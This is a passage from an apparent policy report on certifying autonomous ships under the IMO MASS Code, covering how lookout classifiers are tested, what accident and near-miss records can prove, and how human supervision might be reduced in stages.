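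Under the Code, the tests should verify the mitigation measures in the risk assessment. If the applicant claims that operators correct 95% of flagged errors, a test should check that claim. The test plan should also cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, responses to faults, and fallback states. For the lookout, the tests could include a yacht with its sails half lowered, a fogged lens, or a trawler that starts fishing halfway through the encounter.

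The applicant must also submit a summary of which tasks people and machines perform in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The Administration should be able to judge the operators' workload from it, so the example ship's summary should mention the 98 needless calls.

Some of these rates take a long time to measure. If the supervisor flags every error the classifier makes, it takes 29 errors to show with 95% confidence that it flags at least 90% of them, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. At 20 errors a year, one ship would need almost a year and a half, and a single unflagged error would extend the test. A better classifier makes fewer errors, so testing the supervisor at sea would take longer.

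### Testing at sea under a provisional certificate

Full-scale testing puts an unproven ship among real traffic. The Code therefore provides for provisional certificates for the ship and its ROC. The Administration may issue them once the applicant has tested the individual systems and the Administration has accepted any simulation results and approved the updated design. The certificates limit the tests to a set period and area. The tests should also include extra layers of mitigation, such as operating the ship in a different mode from the one in the final design.

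For a ship with a weak classifier, the obvious extra safeguard is an officer on board who keeps the lookout while the software runs without steering. The officer and the software each record how they classify a vessel and the time of that classification. Reviewers later establish the true type from close-range pictures. One season of this would give error rates for both in the same encounters, a comparison that earlier research lacks.

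Such a trial measures how often the software is wrong, but not how often the supervisor and the remote operator would have prevented a collision, because the officer deals with the yacht first. The applicant needs a second stage in which remote operators answer real calls and the officer intervenes only at an agreed minimum distance. Under the Code, remote operators should in any case take part in realistic tests before the ship receives its final certificate.

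### What accident-free operation can prove

With no accidents in $N$ ship-years, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about $3/N$, by the same calculation used earlier for ship losses. Showing that a MASS has fewer than one accident per 100 ship-years therefore takes about 300 accident-free ship-years. If one accident happens, the bound rises to $4.7/N$ and about 470 ship-years are needed. Two accidents raise that to about 630.

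A two-year trial of one ship without an accident gives an upper bound on the accident rate of 1.5 per ship-year, which is almost no evidence of safety. Ten ships operating for three years without an accident would lower the bound to 0.1 per ship-year, which is still ten times the target.

The calculation also assumes that the ships stay the same. If the developer replaces the classifier every year, 300 ships would have to run each version all year. Combining data from different years is reasonable only if there is a good argument that each new version makes no new kinds of mistake. Under the Code, the ship needs an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect its compatibility, security or stability. An update that improves recognition of trawlers but worsens recognition of yachts might pass as a routine improvement unless the test results are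 broken down by vessel type.

EMSA found that other industries have trouble relying on service experience for similar reasons. Some functional safety standards let developers get software approved as "proven in use", but it is difficult to know whether the software has run with every relevant combination of inputs. Updates may also have changed it, and there may not be enough good data. Experience is still useful. DNV attributes part of the improvement in dynamic positioning systems, which use thrusters to hold a ship in place, to decades of feedback from many vessels, but new autonomous functions do not have that history.

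### What near misses can add

Counting classification errors is much faster than waiting for accidents. The ship in the example has 1,000 relevant encounters a year, so reviewing a year of recordings puts a useful limit on its error rate. If the reviewers find 3 uncorrected errors, the 95% upper bound is about 7.8 per 1,000 encounters. If the ship had no accidents that year, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate would be three a year.

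Near misses, such as passing a yacht at less than an agreed distance, are closer to what the Administration cares about. If there were 100 near misses for every collision, a ship with four collisions per 1,000 ship-years would average one near miss every two and a half years, and a fleet of ten would average four a year. But nobody knows the ratio for MASS, and it may differ from the ratio for conventional ships. An officer who notices a yacht late may still turn hard at the last moment, while software that has confidently misclassified the yacht as a motorboat may keep waiting for it to give way. The count can show that one type of vessel is involved in most near misses, or that an update made them more frequent, but converting it into an accident rate would be guesswork.

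A MASS also cannot record a near miss with a vessel it never detected. The Administration needs other sources to find these cases, such as shore radar and reports from skippers. Under the Code, the ship's logs should contain enough detail to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions, and owners should keep them for at least 30 days. Thirty days of logs would cover about 80 of the 1,000 encounters and one or two classification errors. An Administration that wants to use such data should ask the owner to keep records of every relevant encounter for much longer.

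### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of encounters in a day, including ones too dangerous to stage at sea. It is well suited to checking what the ship does after the classifier makes a mistake. Testers can change the label "sailing vessel" to "motorboat" in repeated encounters, vary the range and the other skipper's reaction, and count the collisions. They can also feed errors to the supervisor and to operators at their consoles, without waiting for those errors to occur on a real ship.

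Simulation cannot cover every possible encounter. If an encounter has ten features, such as range, speed, light and sea state, and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. Running them all at one per second would take more than 300 years. DNV says in the EMSA report that testing, even in a simulator, can usually reveal conditions that lead to failure but cannot show that no such conditions exist.

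Simulation is least reliable for testing the classifier, where it would be most useful. A million simulated encounters without an error give an upper bound of 3 errors per million, but only for the simulator's yachts and weather. If the simulated sails are cleaner and the contrast is sharper than at sea, the real error rate could be a thousand times higher. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but not the error from unrealistic images. Replaying real recordings through new software avoids artificial images, but a recording can't show what would happen if the ship turned, so testers still need a simulator for the manoeuvre.

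Under the Code, simulation may form part of the tests but "should not replace full-scale testing". A sensible division is to measure the classifier's errors on real images, use simulation to estimate how often those errors lead to a collision, and repeat some of the simulated encounters at sea with a test boat. If the ship turns later at sea than in the simulator, the collision estimate is too low.

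### Final approval and the safety case

For final approval, the applicant submits the final design, the test reports and a summary of why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one. The Administration checks whether these documents are consistent with each other. A common way to organise such evidence is a safety case, a type of assurance case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use.

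RBAT produces a long list of rated risks. A safety case adds the reasoning that connects those ratings and the test results to the overall claim. For the ship in the example, the part about yachts might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship seldom meets yachts in conditions that give poor images | Traffic and weather records for the route | The records cover only yachts with AIS |
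| The software misidentifies few of the yachts it meets | Trial with an officer on board | The trial took place in one sunny month |
| The supervisor and operator correct most of the errors | Tests on the classifier's own errors | The testers measured each part separately |
| The remaining errors seldom lead to a collision | Simulation, with some encounters repeated at sea | The simulated skippers always keep clear |
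| A conventional ship would be no safer for yachts | The officer's error rate in the same encounters | The officer knew that it was a test |

The overall claim that the ship is no more dangerous to yachts than a comparable conventional ship depends on all five rows. If the last row is empty, as it may well be, the applicant has described the ship's safety without comparing it with that of a conventional ship.

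Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, argues that autonomous shipping needs safety cases because compliance with detailed rules is not enough for systems spread across a ship, a ROC and several jurisdictions. He accepts that a ship with nobody on board puts no crew in danger, but considers the wider claim that autonomy improves safety unverified. He also argues that the search for hazards must continue throughout the system's life. For a classifier, this means reopening the safety case when the software or the traffic changes, for example when a new marina opens on the route.

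*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) proposes a database of safety evidence for a generic remote operation center, so that applicants do not have to start from nothing for every ship. This could work well for evidence about power supplies and console layouts, but less well for evidence about how accurately operators identify yachts, which depends on each ship's cameras and its link to the center.

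The weakness of a safety case is that the applicant writes it and wants it to succeed. A well-written argument can make weak evidence look adequate, and a busy assessor may check every row without noticing that one is missing. An Administration could give an independent reviewer the raw recordings and have them try to refute the case. The reviewer could start with the classifier's highest-confidence errors.

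The Administration can also approve the ship with conditions. If the evidence comes from daylight trials in winter, the Administration could certify the ship for daylight operation in winter and exclude summer from the operational envelope. The owner would then need new evidence, gathered among yachts, before operating the ship in summer.

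## What ships in service show, and when supervision could be reduced

An owner who must keep an officer on the bridge, or an operator watching full time from shore, pays for both the automation and the watchkeeper. The owner will eventually ask the Administration to accept less supervision, probably citing ships already in service, most of which still have watchkeepers.

### Ships with people still on watch

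Krogness describes two Norwegian vessels, Reach Remote 1 and Marit, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. MarineLink's *Car Carrier Elder Leader Trials Autonomous Nav System* (2026) covers a ship operated by the Japanese company NYK. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* covers a Dutch inland vessel.

| Vessel | What it does | Who can intervene |
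|---|---|---|
| Reach Remote 1, 24 metres long | Maps and inspects the seabed with nobody on board | Remote operators, who run it from shore |
| Marit, all-electric | Crosses the Oslofjord, eventually without a crew | Two people on board, pending final approval |
| Elder Leader, car carrier | Exchanged data with port systems in Singapore in April 2026, using an autonomous navigation system | The master, the bridge team and a pilot |
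| Letitia, 135 metres long | Sailed itself between two terminals in the port of Rotterdam | The skipper |

Reach Remote 1 is the only one of the four ships with nobody on board. Krogness reports that it cuts crew requirements by 75%, but people still operate it remotely. A good safety record would therefore support remote control, but would be very weak evidence about software that identifies vessels. The ship is 24 metres long, so it is almost certainly under 500 gross tonnage, the size at which the MASS Code starts to apply.

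The partners in the Elder Leader trial checked whether the ship and the port could exchange voyage plans, pilotage routes and live video, but did not test the lookout. The Letitia demonstration is more relevant because the ship's software detected and avoided other vessels in regular traffic, though a skipper was ready to act. The software's developers are now building parts of the system into assistance products for skippers, who remain responsible.

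Japan's MEGURI2040 project is larger. According to IMO, the project's second stage uses four vessels and two ROCs to prepare for commercial service. Even if all four vessels sailed for five years without an accident, the upper bound from the earlier calculation would be 0.15 accidents per ship-year, which is far too high to show equivalence.

Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones, and these ships fit that trend. Project announcements are no substitute for incident records, so an assessor who wants to use any of these ships as evidence should ask the owner and the flag state for the log of collisions, near misses and takeovers.

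### Why a clean record is not enough

A supervised ship's accident record measures the software and the human supervisor together. In an invented example, two ships each have 500 encounters in which the other vessel's type matters.

| | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vessels the software misidentifies | 5% | 0.5% |
| Misidentified vessels | 25 | 2.5 |
| Share of these errors the officer corrects | 98% | 80% |
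| Errors left with the officer on watch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors left without the officer | 25 | 2.5 |

The same number of errors go uncorrected on both ships, and their accident records would probably be similar. Removing the officer would multiply those errors by 50 on ship A and by 5 on ship B. Only a count of the officer's corrections can distinguish the two ships, and an owner who has not recorded the corrections cannot work them out later from accident statistics. Years of safe supervised service may therefore be no help in deciding whether to end supervision.

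### The experience-building phase

The IMO plans to collect evidence from ships in service before it makes the Code mandatory, in what it calls the experience-building phase. According to the US Coast Guard, governments and others will submit data on how the Code works, and the IMO will analyse it to find where the Code needs amending.

The phase tests the Code, so it will not establish whether any particular ship is safe enough. It could still help an Administration a great deal, because a pool of ships meets many more trawlers than any one ship does.

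Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, dates the start of the phase to 1 July 2026, when the Code took effect. But nobody has yet agreed what to collect. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee approved the phase in May 2026, and its working group then ran out of time to discuss a framework. The Committee left that to its 112th session, due in December 2026. The IMO has not yet published any decision from that session. IMO gives the draft tasks for the working group there:

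- develop the framework
- design a reporting template, with data fields and formats
- specify the database that will hold the reports
- decide what to ask the IMO's specialist sub-committees to review.

South Korea has proposed an experience-building phase with three stages, modelled on the one for the Ballast Water Management Convention. Japan suggests a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback. One Sea, an industry association, wants standardised data, a search for barriers to new technology, and strict timelines. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency has asked British companies for contributions.

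*IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, from the shipowners' association Shipping Australia, has the most detailed list of useful data. In it, Shahbakhsh proposes that each report state where the ship was, which mode it was in and for how long, who was on board and ashore, who had control, and whether operation was normal, degraded or in a fallback state. She also wants reports of near misses, failed transfers of control and procedures that worked badly, with room for operators to explain what confused them. Her main worry is that the evidence will come from narrow, promotional trials in controlled conditions.

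That worry seems justified, since owners of ships that perform badly have little reason to volunteer the details. An Administration could reduce the bias by making full reporting a condition of the ship's certificate.

Shahbakhsh's list would make the reports much easier to compare, but it has no entry for a vessel that the software misidentified. Such an error might appear as a near miss, and would not appear at all if an officer corrected it early. The reports should also record the software's label, the true type, the time left when somebody corrected the label, and the number of encounters in which the type mattered. That last number is needed to tell whether ten corrections came from a hundred encounters or ten thousand.

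Some delegations want reporting to be less burdensome, and others want it to be practical for developing countries with limited capacity. The ship's computers could fill in most of these fields automatically, but a person still has to establish each object's true type. Checking a random sample of encounters would keep that work manageable.

Shared definitions matter as much as shared data fields. IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, warns in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* that the industry could fragment if every operator, supplier, classification society and regulator interprets the Code separately. If one owner counts a "takeover" whenever an operator touches the controls, and another counts only emergencies, their pooled figures would be misleading.

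### Withdrawing supervision in stages

The stages, thresholds and figures below are suggestions and not part of the Code. They must still fit within the Code, which requires a ship to have a human master and operators who can take over at any time.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the lookout | Evidence needed before moving to the next arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | An officer on the bridge, while the software only records | Error rates for the officer and the software in the same encounters |
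| Officer supervises | Software, with an officer watching on the bridge | Few errors that only the officer corrected |
| Operator supervises, crew in reserve | Software, with one operator ashore watching one ship, and an officer on board who can be called | Operators correct errors in time using the ship's own video, and the officer is hardly ever needed |
| Operator supervises, nobody on board | As above, without the officer | Very few errors that the operator finds without an alert |
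| Shared operator | Software, with one operator watching several ships | None, because the Code does not allow supervision to end |

Under STCW, the officer of the watch is expected to be on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it, so moving the watch ashore raises a legal question. The adopted Code lets an Administration designate a ROC as such a place. During the negotiations, one delegation objected that there was too little experience of ROCs to decide this and wanted to wait for evidence from the experience-building phase. An Administration could meet that concern by making the designation temporary and keeping an officer on board during that period.

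Sharing an operator among several ships is harder to justify than it looks, because a confident misidentification triggers no alert. In the design that Krogness describes, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information from each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and switches their screens to a full view of it. If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes responsibility for some of them. This deals sensibly with workload, but nobody would be looking at the full view when a confident misidentification happened. The decision to share operators should therefore depend mainly on how rare confident errors are.

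IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) pointed out that the draft ROC certificate allowed for only one ship, although IACS expected one workstation to connect to several. Since a ROC still needs a separate certificate for each ship, the operator's combined workload could be unreasonable even if each certificate looked reasonable on its own.

**What to log.** Four counts are useful, but each can improve for the wrong reason.

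| Count | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected classifications | How often the software needs a person | It falls if people stop checking |
| Late alerts | How often the operator gets too little time | Software that never raises an alert has no late ones |
| Takeovers | How often a person has to steer | Some come from distrust of software that was right |
| Near misses | How often the whole arrangement nearly fails | The ship cannot count vessels it never detected |

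The log should record whether the software requested each takeover, because an unrequested takeover may mean that the software failed to detect that it had reached its limits.

Corrections include only the errors that the supervisor noticed. To estimate the rest, a second reviewer can go through the same recordings without seeing the corrections. Suppose the supervisor corrected 20 errors, and the reviewer finds 15, of which the supervisor had corrected 12. The supervisor therefore seems to catch 12 out of 15, or 80%, which puts the total at about 20 / 0.8 = 25. Together they found 23, so both missed about two. The real number of missed errors is probably higher, because a yacht that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other. Close-range pictures would help the reviewer identify such yachts.

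**When to take a step.** Before removing a person, the Administration should ask how many errors only that person corrected. If $E$ is the number of errors the supervised ship leaves uncorrected, and $R$ is the number that nobody but the departing person would have corrected, the ship will leave roughly

$$E + R$$

errors without them. Measuring $R$ requires the officer to hold back until an agreed distance, as in the second stage of the provisional trial described earlier.

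Suppose 2,000 encounters leave 1 error uncorrected, and the officer corrects 2 others that nothing else would have corrected. Without the officer, 3 errors would have remained, or 1.5 per 1,000 encounters, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.9 per 1,000. If an attentive officer on a comparable conventional ship leaves 4 per 1,000, the ship just passes, because the upper bound is below that rate. If the officer had corrected 12 errors instead of 2, 13 would have remained without the officer, or 6.5 per 1,000, and the ship would have failed. The comparison treats the conventional officer's rate as known, so the parallel running must also last long enough to measure that rate well.

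The overall figure is not enough. If only 200 of the 2,000 vessels were trawlers, the upper bound on the error rate for trawlers would be 15 per 1,000 even if every one were classified correctly. The Administration could still approve the step for routes away from fishing grounds. It should limit approval in the same way by season and light.

Each step also changes the task summary in the ship's record, which gives the Administration a natural occasion to review the evidence.

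### What should reverse a step

It should take much less evidence to restore supervision than to remove it, because the cost of a mistaken reversal is a few months of an officer's wages. Some single events justify an immediate return to the previous arrangement:

- the ship misses an object on a collision course
- the ship stands on for a sailing or fishing vessel until somebody has to make an emergency turn
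- an operator receives an alert too late to act on it.

A change of conditions, such as a new version of the classifier, a different camera, or a summer regatta on the route, should have the same effect until the owner has new evidence. After a minor update, replaying old recordings through the new software would often be enough to restore the step.

Gradual deterioration calls for a limit on the number of corrected classifications per month. If a ship normally has 2, the Administration could require an investigation at 6, since random variation would produce 6 or more only about once in five years. But if the true rate doubled to 4 a month, the chance of reaching 6 in any one month would be only about 21%, and detection would take nearly five months on average. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The limit should also rise and fall with traffic, since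 a busy August produces more corrections than a quiet February with the same software.

Limits like these give everyone on the project a reason to log fewer corrections. An operator who knows that a sixth correction will bring back the officer, and perhaps end the ROC contract, may decide that the fifth was not an error. Automatic logging helps, as does a rule that treats unreported errors more severely than reported ones. A sudden fall in corrections deserves as much attention as a rise, because it may mean that errors are going unreported.

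It also has to be physically possible to reverse a reduction in supervision. An owner can send an officer back only if the ship still has a bridge and a cabin. Otherwise, the ship can only return to closer supervision from shore or stay in port. The same applies if the owner has dismissed all the officers who know the ship. Removing the crew's quarters should therefore require much stronger evidence than leaving them empty for a year, even though the lookout is the same in both cases.

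### How fast should this go?

Operators have a reasonable case for moving quickly. Krogness cites a 2021 forecast by the shipping associations BIMCO and ICS that the industry would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. Work ashore could attract people who want to live with their families and wheelchair users who cannot work on board. A shore crew that watches several ships also costs less. In *MASS Code*, a September 2026 IMarEST article, Panos Stavrakakis of the Cyprus Marine and Maritime Institute says that regulators and classification societies should help remove barriers to investment, "perceived or real". Even with that help, he expects that "momentum will be slow".

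The shortage of seafarers is a better argument for moving watchkeepers ashore than for leaving software unsupervised. Staffing needs fall substantially only if each operator supervises several ships, and that is the step that most needs accurate object classification.

Operators could add that caution can prevent the evidence from ever being gathered. If each step takes one ship two years, the sequence above would take most of a decade, with the owner paying for both the software and the people throughout, and few owners would start. IACS (2026) calls the absence of clear requirements the primary obstacle to developing MASS, and supports the experience-building phase. This part of the operators' case is strong. If an Administration publishes its thresholds before the first voyage, the owner can work out what a step will cost, and the test is no easier to pass.

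The argument for caution came up repeatedly when the IMO adopted the Code. The IMO recorded the view that the 2030 target for the mandatory Code should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. Several delegations also raised the limited capacity of developing countries to oversee such ships. One State pointed to possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with more autonomy, and reiterated its right to regulate the entry of MASS into its waters. An owner could therefore satisfy the flag state and still need an officer on board to enter a particular port.

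The pace also affects seafarers' livelihoods. The Cook Islands thought the draft Code gave too little weight to the human element, and asked how the IMO would ensure a just transition to other work for the many seafarers from developing countries. New jobs in a Norwegian ROC may not go to the people who lose jobs at sea. The risk to jobs is a serious reason to plan the change, but it is separate from whether a ship is safe. An Administration that used the lookout test to protect jobs would make the test less credible.

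Seafarers also have a safety argument. They crew the fishing boats and small cargo ships that a MASS might misidentify, and those who stay on board during a trial may have to handle an emergency after hours of inactivity.

Caution can also benefit operators. Shahbakhsh thinks a single incident could expose weaknesses serious enough to reduce confidence and slow the move to a mandatory Code, so one owner who removes the watch too early could delay all the others.

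Pooling data would speed up the process without lowering the standard. Ten similar ships with the same software and cameras, each with 1,000 relevant encounters a year, would reach 2,000 encounters in about ten weeks. A step that applied all year round would still take at least a year, because the ships would have to sail through all four seasons. The owners would also have to share their errors with each other and with the Administration, and competitors would probably be more reluctant to do that than to wait.
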